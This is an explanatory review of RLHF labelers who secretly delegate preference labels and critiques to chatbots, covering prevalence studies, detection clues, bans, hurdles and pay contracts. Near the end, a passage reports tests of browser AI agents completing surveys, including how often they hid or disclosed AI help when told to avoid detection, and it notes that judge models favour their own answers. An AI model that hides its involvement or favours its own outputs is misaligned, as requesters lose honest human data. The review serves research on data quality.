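# Eliciting honest human feedback when labelers may quietly delegate to language models

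## How paid human feedback trains language models, and what delegation changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The people who do this work are called labelers, and most are paid. They compare, rate or criticise the model's answers, or write better ones. The developer then adjusts the model towards the answers they favoured. Whoever pays for the work is the requester, whether a developer, a vendor working for one, or an academic researcher.

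Delegation is the undisclosed use of a language model to produce a label or text that the requester wanted from the labeler personally. Estimates of how common it is vary widely, but it clearly happens. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several contractors who had lost their jobs over it. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid any use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

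### From one click to a trained model

The best-known early method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. For about 13,000 prompts, the team collected demonstrations, which are answers written to show the model how to behave, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked four to nine answers that models had written. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers make 36), and each pair yields a preference label, a statement of which answer is better.

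Labelling interfaces today look much like earlier ones. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how a contractor for OpenAI picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Other interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though requesters commonly reduce the response to A or B before training on it.

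Suppose the prompt asks for help in declining a wedding invitation. Answer A is short and warm, answer B is thorough and offers three versions, and the labeler clicks A. The requester now holds a prompt, two answers and a choice. These go into the training of a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, r, for any answer to any prompt. The number is supposed to track how much people would like the answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

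P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a person picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher.

Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model currently scores A above B by 1 and the labeler picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the gap the other way nearly three times as hard. The strength of the push is one minus the probability that the formula gave to the choice, so it is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. A label that goes against the current scores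 therefore changes them most, whether or not the labeler thought about it.

The last stage needs no labelers. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts. An error in the reward model therefore affects many answers that no labeler saw. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, but this method depends on the labels just as much.

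Requesters buy more than preference labels. InstructGPT's labelers also rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Written critiques, like those in Project Lily, explain what is wrong with an answer. Language models have since openly taken over much of this work. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models now write most demonstrations better than people can at scale, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows what proportions of human and model-generated data they use.

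### Why careless work is hard to see

A requester has little way to tell whether a labeler really read both wedding answers. If the task were to say whether a photograph shows a cat, someone could check the label by looking at the photograph. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preferences have no correct answer to check against, because two careful people may like different answers. The finished model's performance doesn't help much either, because it reflects everybody's labels at once and is known only after training.

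InstructGPT's labelers, who were screened and trained for the project, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so disagreeing with a colleague on about a quarter of items is normal. The effect on the model also shows up late. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer hoping to see the model improve by week four or five. The results at that point reflect the combined work of everyone on the project.

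Economists would call paid labeling a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays for effort it cannot observe. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model the labeler's payoff as the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort. If the pay is the same regardless of effort, a labeler who cares only about pay and effort does the least work that will be accepted.

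Payment by the task strengthens the incentive to delegate. If a comparison pays $1 and takes five minutes to do properly, a careful labeler earns $12 an hour. A labeler who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict in one minute earns $60 an hour. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 to more than $10, and that of a label from a leading model at under a cent. Labelers can have other motives too. The contractor who admitted to Cox having used AI spoke of needing "a little boost" and of finding no joy in the work.

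Before chatbots existed, labelers could already shirk by clicking at random, which is quicker than asking a model. But random clicking produces bad work, and requesters can often detect it by including a few easy items. Getting an answer from a chatbot takes slightly longer, but the result usually looks like acceptable work.

### Forms of delegation

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) places delegation to language models on a continuum from a little help with wording to handing over the entire task, with no clear cut-offs. A case's position on this continuum determines how much of the labeler's own judgment reaches the requester.

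A labeler who copies a model's choice contributes no judgment of their own. They paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot, its reply favours B, and they click B. A labeler who has a model write a whole text contributes almost as little. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) had workers summarize a medical text of about 400 words. A chatbot can do such a task from one paste, leaving the labeler at most to decide whether the result will do.

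Polishing is a milder form of delegation, in which the labeler forms a view and writes it down, and a model tidies the prose. Most of the labeler's judgment survives, though perhaps less than the labeler supposes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which even light editing by a model altered the meaning and voice of a text. Some requesters allow no such help. An OpenAI project document that Cox obtained forbids contractors who check other contractors' work from using Grammarly or machine translation.

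Asking for advice is the hardest form of delegation to classify. A labeler may ask a chatbot what to look for in a legal answer and then decide alone, or may ask which answer is better and let the verdict influence their choice. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people relied too heavily on AI suggestions even when the suggestions were wrong. A labeler who asked which answer was better might still honestly report having made up their own mind.

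In the most complete form of delegation, an agent does the whole task. Agents are programs built on language models that operate a web browser. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary assisted use because they can navigate a site and complete a task with many steps on their own. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports no sign that any participant used one in its experiments, which ran in July and August 2025, before such agents were widely available. Companies have since begun selling them to the public. Rilla and colleagues note that some agents can return control to a person when a page asks for proof of humanity, and one person can run several at once.

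People mix these uses when AI is openly allowed. In a story-writing experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 100 participants who were given an AI tool made 357 requests. Of these, 38% were for edits, 30% for a full draft, 14% for opinions or help with the story and 3% for spelling or grammar. Labelers who hide their use may divide it differently, but there is no reason to expect all of them to use AI only for polishing.

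### Why text leaves traces and a click does not

When a labeler has a chatbot write a critique, the few hundred words they submit may reveal that a model wrote it. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed language-model use in written answers they had paid for. Among those 44, 63.6% had recognised it by an AI-like style, 31.8% by close similarities between different workers' answers, and 31.8% by leftover formatting marks. OpenAI's contractors watch for repetitive words and too many em dashes. None of these clues is reliable, because people also write blandly and a careful prompt can make a model write less blandly, but they give a reviewer something to examine.

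A preference label is one of two letters, so a label chosen after ten minutes' thought looks the same as one copied from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues observe that the usual detectors of machine-written text rely on style, which a single letter doesn't have. Replacing the two letters with an eight-point scale makes delegation hardly any easier to detect.

When and how a labeler clicks can still raise suspicion. Unusual speed was as common a clue as style in the Velutharambath survey, and the agents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* left distinctive patterns of input. But a labeler can wait before clicking, or read the chatbot's verdict on a phone and move the mouse by hand. That leaves the labels themselves. A single label doesn't show where it came from, but a few hundred from the same labeler may form a pattern when compared with other people's labels on the same items.

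### Random labels and delegated labels

The pattern to look for depends on how a careless labeler behaves. In Liu and colleagues' model of pay and effort, a labeler who makes no effort flips a coin. One contractor admitted in an interview with Cox to choosing at random on some tasks, and to deliberately picking the worst answer on others. But random choice does not describe a labeler who delegates to a language model.

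Zhang and colleagues call what a labeler learns about an item a signal. They distinguish the high-effort signal, which comes from thinking the item through, from the cheap signal, which comes from a shortcut such as asking a language model. Unlike coin flips by different labelers, which are independent, cheap signals from language models are strongly correlated, sometimes more strongly than high-effort signals, because labelers consult the same model or models trained on similar data.

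For example, 60% of careful people might choose A on an item for which the chatbot that labelers consult chooses A only 5% of the time.

| Share of labels that are careless | Share choosing A if the careless click at random | Share choosing A if the careless copy the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 58% | 49% |
| 30% | 57% | 43.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 32.5% |

Random labels move the result towards 50% but never past it. When 30% of labels are random, the fitted Bradley-Terry gap falls from 0.41 to 0.28, which still favours A, so a requester who buys enough labels will get the order right. Copied labels reverse the majority once they exceed about 18% of all labels. At 30%, the gap is −0.26, and buying more labels from the same crowd makes the wrong order more certain.

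The example is deliberately a bad case. On many items, the chatbot and most people would make the same choice, so a copied label doesn't change the majority, though it can make opinion look more one-sided than it is. How much the requester loses also depends on what the human labels were for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three views of their purpose.

Comparing labelers with one another, the natural way to catch random clicking, also fails when labelers delegate. On the item in the table, two careful labelers agree 52% of the time and two random clickers 50%. Two labelers who each ask the chatbot agree 90.5% of the time, while a careful labeler agrees with either of them only 41% of the time. If enough people delegate, the careful labeler looks like the outlier.

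Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while data from models is low-noise and high-bias. Random clicking adds noise, whereas delegation adds a model's bias to data that the developer labels and pays for as human. One well-documented bias is that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers over those of other models. If labelers consult the same chatbot that the developer is training, the reward model will learn that favouritism as if it were a human preference.

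## How often labelers use language models

The harm from delegation depends on how common it is. In the example above, copied labels reversed the majority once they passed about 18% of the total. Published estimates of model use range from 1% of submissions to 84% of participants.

Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted. Some asked whether a person had ever used a model, while others asked whether a model wrote a particular text. Most of the people they studied were answering academic surveys or summarizing texts, not comparing chatbot answers for an AI developer. They worked on Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, two marketplaces for small online jobs where researchers also buy training data. Several of the studies also count help from a model even when no rule forbade it, which is broader than delegation.

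### Summaries of medical abstracts, 2023

The best-known early estimate dates from June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so their estimate is a poor guide to less laborious tasks.

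GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the team had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector to tell human text from machine text. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that people had written for a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. The machine examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions the workers saw. The team trained a small language model on both sets, and it was right 97% of the time on abstracts left out of its training.

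The detector gives each summary a probability of being machine-written, so the estimated share depends on the threshold. A threshold of 50% counts 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written, while a threshold of 98% counts 15 (33%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates are wide, together spanning 20% to 61%.

The task page also recorded typing and pasting, data the detector did not use. People had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but often this was just a phrase from the abstract. Thirteen of the 41 had little text in common with the abstract, so the pasted words probably came from somewhere else, and the detector flagged ten of those 13. It flagged none of the five summaries that people had typed without pasting. This is only weak evidence that it rarely flags human writing, since a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all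 human-written summaries would still clear all five about 24% of the time.

A month later a larger team, which included two Prolific employees, gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* reports three estimates from this group. Counting every summary above 50% gives 33.3%. Averaging the detector's probabilities, after adjusting them to match how often it is right, gives 35.2%. Correcting the simple count for the detector's known errors gives 35.4%. The usual form of that correction is:

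true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the detector catches 92% of machine-written summaries and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flagged 33.3% of all summaries, the share actually written by machine would be 35.5%, because the machine summaries it misses outnumber the human ones it flags.

The three figures agree closely, but they all depend on one detector. All three would be too high if people in 2023 wrote more like ChatGPT than people in 2019 did. Copying behaviour gives a separate check. The detector flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the rest, a stronger result than on Mechanical Turk.

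Nobody had told these 168 people to avoid AI. In a follow-up three weeks later, the estimated share using AI was 28% among people who received no such instruction and still 24% among those the researchers had directly asked not to use it. For this kind of task in 2023, an estimate of a quarter to a third seems sound for Prolific, and the Mechanical Turk estimate is plausible but rough.

### Surveys with a few written answers, 2025

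Summarizing is close to the worst case. Most surveys consist of boxes to tick and a few sentences to write, and for these the Prolific figures are much lower. *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports on a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. The study flagged anyone who admitted to using a model, who both copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every open question. This flagged four of the 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of the 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%).

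There was no ground truth for which of those answers a model wrote. The rules would flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor and miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer from a phone. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of the participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 49 accounts may have been working together or belonged to the same person. The Mechanical Turk figure is good evidence that the platform's data were bad, but weaker evidence about what a typical labeler does.

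The Prolific figure has better support. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) examined keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies run between May and July 2025. They flagged people who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answers had characters, then compared keystrokes and answers by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted text they couldn't have typed, despite measures to deter them. Keystrokes can't show whether the text came from a chatbot or another person, so this figure too includes every kind of outsourcing.

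Rilla and colleagues reported a much higher figure, finding signs of model use in up to 45% of submissions to their own lab's studies. Some signs were obvious, such as the answer "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But *A Penny for Your Prompts* describes the 45% as the share of people who copied or pasted, which makes it an upper bound on model use.

In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free text from paid crowds said they had noticed model use. That 44% is a share of researchers, not of labelers, and a researcher who had noticed only one case would count. The other 56 may have received no model-written submissions or may never have checked. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share who had noticed model use was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. Nine of the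 survey's 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

### What people admit to

The simplest way to find out how often labelers use language models is to ask them. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero. Roughly a third said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often. The most common reason was that they wanted help expressing their thoughts.

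In June 2026, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues asked 1,201 Prolific users in Germany a more detailed question (*Hybrid Panels*, 2026). Only 6% said they used AI to generate answers or pick multiple-choice options. About another fifth said they used it for minor changes of wording, and 73% said they didn't use it at all. The first two groups total 27%, close to the earlier figure of a third, which suggests that much of the AI use people admit to is minor rewording.

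Labelers probably underreport their use of language models. In the 2023 follow-up on Prolific, 31 people either finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of them admitted to using a model. In the drone survey, all 150 Prolific participants denied using one, including five whose copying and pasting had looked suspicious, even though they were promised that their answer wouldn't affect their pay.

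Survey researchers use list experiments for questions that people may not answer honestly. Participants see several statements and report only how many are true of them. Some lists include the sensitive statement and others leave it out, and the difference between the average counts gives the share of people for whom it is true. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used this method in a July 2026 survey of 2,500 Prolific users, reported in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They estimated that 14.2% had ever used AI on a Prolific study, while 11.3% of those asked directly said they had. The gap is small enough to be chance, so people don't seem to be hiding much AI use out of shame. They may simply forget a single use among hundreds of studies.

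### What chat histories show

The same team also observed the behaviour directly. Prolific users who were on ChatGPT at least once a week had donated their chat histories for an earlier project. The team asked them for their Prolific records too and matched the two by time. The resulting data covered 408 people and 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Whenever someone had written to ChatGPT during a task, a language model classified whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. Its classifications matched a human coder's in 88 of a sample of 100 such tasks.

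The 408 people had used ChatGPT to help with 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate did not rise detectably over the three years. Most of them (68%) had used it at least once, which is compatible with the low rate because they had made about 1,750 submissions each on average. Only 21 people, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate drops to 0.4%.

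This is the strongest evidence available on how often people on such platforms use a chatbot, because it doesn't rely on memory, honesty or a detector of machine-written prose. The figure may still be too low, because about three-quarters of the group also used other chatbots at least monthly, and Sehgal and colleagues had no access to those histories. People with a lot to hide may also not have volunteered. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users should push the figure up. Even three times the measured rate would be far below the 18% that reversed the majority in the earlier example.

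The 1% average covers more than 127,000 studies, many of which gave people little reason to use a chatbot, so it is compatible with rates of 8 or 9% in surveys with several open questions and about a third for summaries. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, also reviews the evidence by task type and puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at nearly a third. Sehgal's team found more assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, which suggests that it will be more common in demanding labeling work than in a two-minute questionnaire.

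Requesters either rarely noticed AI assistance or rarely acted on it. They approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost exactly the same rate as for unassisted ones. Based on the chats, 60 of the approved submissions came from studies that explicitly banned AI.

### Programs that answer on their own

None of these figures are meant to count AI agents that complete surveys on their own. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reply to Westwood* that alarmed accounts of AI in surveys confuse such agents with people who consult a chatbot. An agent on a real platform needs an account with a credible history, and getting one is harder than passing the checks in one survey.

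Estimates of how many survey responses come from agents differ. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like the crude scripts that have plagued online surveys for decades than like language models. The flagged responses were poor, whereas real chatbots that the team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

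Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific paid for this study, built the detector and employs two of the authors. The detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that agents could pass survey checks, objected that outsiders can't verify the result because they have no access to the detector. The conflict of interest is real, although Gordon and Rothschild also helped write the 2023 study that found a third of Prolific participants using models, which was an unflattering result for the company.

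*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports higher numbers. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. Some who failed may have been people pasting in a chatbot's answers, which would explain part of the difference. Both studies found a wide gap between the best and worst platforms, so a requester's choice of platform matters more than the average rate across platforms.

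### Inside AI training projects

The evidence about people paid to train commercial models consists of testimony and leaked documents. Cox published the fullest account on the news site 404 Media in September 2026. It draws on three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects, a fourth who had trained models for several companies, and internal documents. All four spoke anonymously, the first three because they weren't permitted to talk to the press. According to one document, a project can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

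One contractor said they saw people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Two of the three sources confirmed that contractors had been dismissed. Contractors post examples of work in the projects' Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and one source said the answer is usually yes. A contractor who admitted to using AI showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

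The documents also tell reviewers how to catch language model use. Reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They must not tell suspected labelers what gave them away, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily. The instructions say to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The clues include very fast work as well as the wording and punctuation described earlier. Enforcement therefore depends on one contractor's reading of another's prose, and reviewers are bound to miss some users and accuse some innocent people.

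Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company pointed to its ban and told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement and invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. That statement, the letter and the matching accounts make it hard to doubt that dismissals happen, but we can't estimate a rate from them. "Tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and contractors who talk to a reporter aren't a random sample.

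An earlier case involves Scale AI, another large supplier of labels. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises an *Inc.* investigation into a Scale project that trained Google's models between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents recorded problems with "spam", which covered gibberish, wrong information and "GPT-generated thought processes". The company advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, the kind of detector that the OpenAI instructions forbid. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company removed spam before anything reached customers.

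Pay and time pressure may add to the temptation to use language models. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

### The missing figure for preference labels

There appears to be no published measurement of how often labelers delegate preference labels. Nearly all the estimates above concern written text.

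The chat histories provide the closest figure for preference labels. ChatGPT had helped with a choice, a rating or an exact answer in 52.6% of the assisted submissions, or about 0.5% of all submissions. But that category mixes opinion scales with quiz questions and arithmetic. Sehgal and colleagues categorized evaluation and annotation tasks, which would include preference labels, separately from other tasks. Their published results merge those tasks with attitudes and personal questions, so their data may contain a closer figure. The 6% that Romberg and colleagues report also combines written and multiple-choice answers.

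The drone survey suggests indirectly that people who delegate their writing to a model may still answer multiple-choice questions themselves. One such question tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them, but only 67% of the people flagged for model use did, compared with 91% of the others. Many of the flagged people had apparently pasted in their written answers and clicked through the rest without much attention.

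Low rates of language model use make sense in ordinary surveys, where asking a chatbot takes longer than ticking a box. But delegating a careful comparison of two long answers saves a labeler several minutes, so the survey rates may understate how often labelers delegate in preference labeling.

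## The case for keeping language models out: bans, hurdles, monitoring and test questions

A requester can buy a language model's opinion of two answers for less than a cent. Paying a dollar or more for the same label makes sense only if a person supplies the judgment, so a requester who receives a delegated label has not received what they paid for, even if the label is good. The direct remedy is to forbid language models, make them awkward to use and check that labelers comply.

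Some researchers think crowd workers should never use language models. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked when such use might be acceptable, 14 of 120 respondents said never, often arguing that if model output is good enough "there is no reason to crowdsource in the first place".

The evidence on prevalence also supports a ban. A few persistent users on Prolific account for most of the assisted submissions, so removing those users would eliminate most of the problem. Unlike the statistical remedies, a ban doesn't require a theory of how one person's opinions relate to another's.

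### Requests and hurdles

The best test of these measures is the follow-up experiment in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. On 23 July 2023, the team randomly split 720 Prolific users into nine groups and paid them £10 an hour to summarize medical abstracts. The instructions made no request about AI, asked people indirectly to use their own words, or told them directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that researchers would be monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The team estimated model use in each group with the detector it had trained for its first study.

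| Instructions | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

With no measures, an estimated 27.6% of summaries came from a language model (95% confidence interval 21.0% to 34.6%). A direct request combined with an image cut this to 15.9% (11.9% to 20.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the reduction is probably real, but more than half of the model use remained. The indirect request had almost no effect. The team found no sign that requests and hurdles strengthened or weakened each other, so a requester who uses both can expect roughly the sum of their effects.

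A cruder measure gave similar results. The share of people who finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from the ChatGPT website fell from 10.9% with no countermeasures to 4.0% with the direct request and the image. It fell to zero with the direct request and blocked pasting, but blocking pasting itself prevents stray text from being pasted in, so the zero is weaker evidence than it seems.

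Among summaries that the detector classified as human, those written after a direct request not to use a language model kept 6.2% fewer of the keywords that carry an abstract's essential information. Part of that drop could mean the request worked. Machine-written summaries kept more keywords (40.1%, against 31.2% for human ones), so average retention would fall if the request discouraged some people whose model use the detector would have missed. The rest of the drop suggests that honest people did slightly worse work after being told not to cheat. This should worry a requester who wants good summaries more than one who wants to know how people summarize, because weaker summaries may simply be what unaided people write.

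The team also warned that strict measures may make users less willing to admit to using a model. In the groups with ordinary text, a direct request reduced the share admitting it from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the detector's estimate of actual use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. On these numbers, the request mostly discouraged people from admitting use. But each group had only about 80 members, and in the groups with blocked pasting, the share admitting use was higher with the direct request (9.1% against 4.9%), so the evidence is weak at best.

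Later evidence on asking people not to use AI is more encouraging but more limited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the survey about drones and privacy, one group of 50 Prolific users first saw a page that explained why the researchers needed real people's opinions and asked them to agree to work without AI. The study's rules flagged none of them, compared with four of the 50 who saw no such page, but chance could easily produce that difference. The study still recommends the request because it is free and tells honest people what the researchers expect.

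Blocking copying and pasting went worse. The researchers tried it on 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% had used a model. They had flagged 83.7% of the unrestricted group there, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the original rules relied on copying and pasting and the researchers had to judge the restricted group by other evidence. In the restricted group, 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Also, 13.7% of responses arrived without any keystroke data, which suggests that some people had interfered with the page's scripts. The block may have turned some delegated answers into junk. Neither is human judgment, but junk is better for a requester because it is easier to spot.

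Requests not to use AI had their clearest effect on AI agents. In February 2026 the same researchers ran three commercial browser agents through the survey 270 times. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Anthropic's Claude agent completed 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary survey and none of the 30 in which the survey asked for work without AI. Perplexity's agent dropped from 21 completions in 30 runs to seven. Across all versions, the agents truthfully reported AI help in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Telling an agent to avoid detection made it less likely to finish. A sentence forbidding AI may therefore currently do more to stop an agent than a person with a chatbot, but that depends on how companies train their agents, which requesters can't control.

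Technical hurdles also become less effective over time. Within months of the 2023 experiment, as its team noted, chatbots could read images, and new tools let people consult a model without copying anything. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect sudden shifts in how workers use AI. In the paper's model, a worker weighs doing a task against delegating it and checking the result. A small improvement in the AI can make the worker switch abruptly from doing the task to delegating it, or from checking the AI's work to not checking it. A hurdle that halves model use one year may therefore have little effect the next.

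### Watching how people work

To detect model use, researchers mostly look for signs of it in the text or in the worker's behaviour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* compared several of these signs. It recorded typing, copying, pasting, mouse clicks and switches between browser tabs, and two people independently rated how likely each participant was to have used a model.

The raters mostly agreed with each other, and the rules on pasting and self-reports had already flagged 80% of the participants they suspected. But the raters accepted 11 flagged participants as human. Two questions also helped distinguish flagged participants from the rest. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153. When asked for the shape of a red ball, flagged participants usually answered "sphere" or "spherical", while the others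 tended to write "round" or "circle".

Other signs were weaker. Flagged and unflagged participants clicked the mouse about equally often. Frequent tab switching classified 79.9% of participants correctly, but flagging nobody would have been right for 76.9%. Flagged participants took longer than unflagged ones, with a median of about ten minutes against six, so speed was no help as a clue, though many researchers and OpenAI's reviewers treat it as one.

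The study had no proof of who had used a model, so all of these comparisons test the signs against the researchers' own suspicions. Also, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific, so some of the signs may distinguish the two platforms' users rather than people who used a model from people who didn't.

Software meant to recognise machine-written text has a poor reputation among researchers. In the Velutharambath survey, only five of the 44 respondents who had noticed model use had relied on it. Detectors learn from examples of human and machine writing, and they are less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text and on text that a person and a model wrote together. The detector in the 2023 experiment avoided this problem because the team had trained it on examples from the same task, but few requesters have such examples.

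When cheating is rare, a ban looks workable but is hard to enforce fairly, because many of the answers that even a good detector flags are human-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 8% of answers are machine-written, it flags 11.8% of all answers, and 39% of those are human-written. If only 1% are machine-written, the rate found in the chat histories, 85% of the flagged answers are human-written.

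Mistakes of this kind cost people money. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, while 13 did nothing. But if enforcement is lenient, labelers have little reason to take the rule seriously.

Hurdles also interfere with monitoring. Pasting is the most useful trace a requester can record, and blocking pasting removes that trace. Both the 2023 team and the drone-survey researchers made this point, and the latter advise requesters to leave pasting enabled and monitor it.

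Preference labels contain no prose to examine, so the requester can only check how the labeler behaves on the page. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labeled posts about well-being, explicitly banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of an item. It also put three attention checks, items that told the labeler which answer to give, into every batch of 30 posts and discarded the batch if the labeler failed two. The researchers considered these safeguards essential but didn't claim that they could exclude AI completely.

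Stricter supervision would keep out more language model use. Requesters could record labelers' screens, require a locked-down browser like those universities use for remote exams, or bring the work into an office. One of Velutharambath's respondents prefers a small in-house group with regular random checks. In-house work is probably the most reliable option, because a supervisor can see what a labeler is doing instead of inferring it from traces. It is also intrusive, expensive, and hard to extend to a project with 10,000 contractors working from home.

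### Paying for performance on checked items

A requester can also check some of the labels, without watching the labeler work, and tie pay to the results. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out what such a contract can achieve. In their model, a labeler's effort is η (eta), the share of items that the labeler thinks through, and the labeler flips a coin on the rest. The requester announces a contract that bases pay on the results for n checked items, and the labeler then chooses the η that leaves them best off.

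One kind of check compares the label with an expert's. The labeler's chance of agreeing with the expert is

P(agree) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c depends on how clear-cut the items are. For a single item, c = 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful labeler picks answer A and q is the chance that the expert does. Take an item on which both probabilities are 60%. Then c is 0.04, so a fully careful labeler agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. If both probabilities are 95%, c is 0.81, and the careful labeler agrees 90.5% of the time while the coin-flipper is still at 50%.

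Checking close calls therefore reveals almost nothing about effort. On three of the four preference datasets that the team examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per person to tell careful labelers from somewhat careless ones. A labeler might produce 1,000 labels a week, and a requester who could afford to have experts review several hundred of them could hire the experts to do the labeling instead.

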